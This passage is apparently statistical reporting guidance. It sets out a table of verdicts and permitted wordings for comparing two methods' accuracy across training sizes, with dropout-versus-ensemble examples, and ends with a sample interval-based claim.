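Each verdict depends on the intervals for the gap across all the training sizes, adjusted for the number of sizes. The last column classifies three of Zhan and colleagues' comparisons between dropout and deep ensembles, using their threshold of 0.95 without further adjustment:

| Verdict | Evidence | Wording it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at all sizes | The interval excludes zero in the same direction at every size | "A had higher expected accuracy than B at every size tested, from 25 to 400 photographs" | Kin8nm: dropout is better from 30 to 500 examples |
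| Better only above some n | The interval favours A at the larger sizes, and includes zero or favours B at the smaller ones | "A was better from 200 photographs upward. Below that, B was better" or "Below that, the results do not separate them" | Synthetic: the ensemble is better at 30 examples and dropout from 50 upward |
| Undecided | The interval includes zero at the sizes that matter | "The runs do not show which is better. The true gap at 300 photographs could be anywhere from 1 point in B's favour to 3 in A's" | Concrete: neither method reaches 0.95 at any size |

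A claim that one approach is "better at all sizes" applies only to the sizes tested. An "undecided" result does not show that the approaches are equally good, which would take an equivalence test. For the five subsets in this section, the team could write: "With 300 training photographs, A's accuracy was 1.4 points higher than B's on the same 500 test photographs (95% interval 0.6 to 2.2, five subsets)." The team should add that pairs of subsets share 66 training photographs on average, and that the gap for new patients could be zero.
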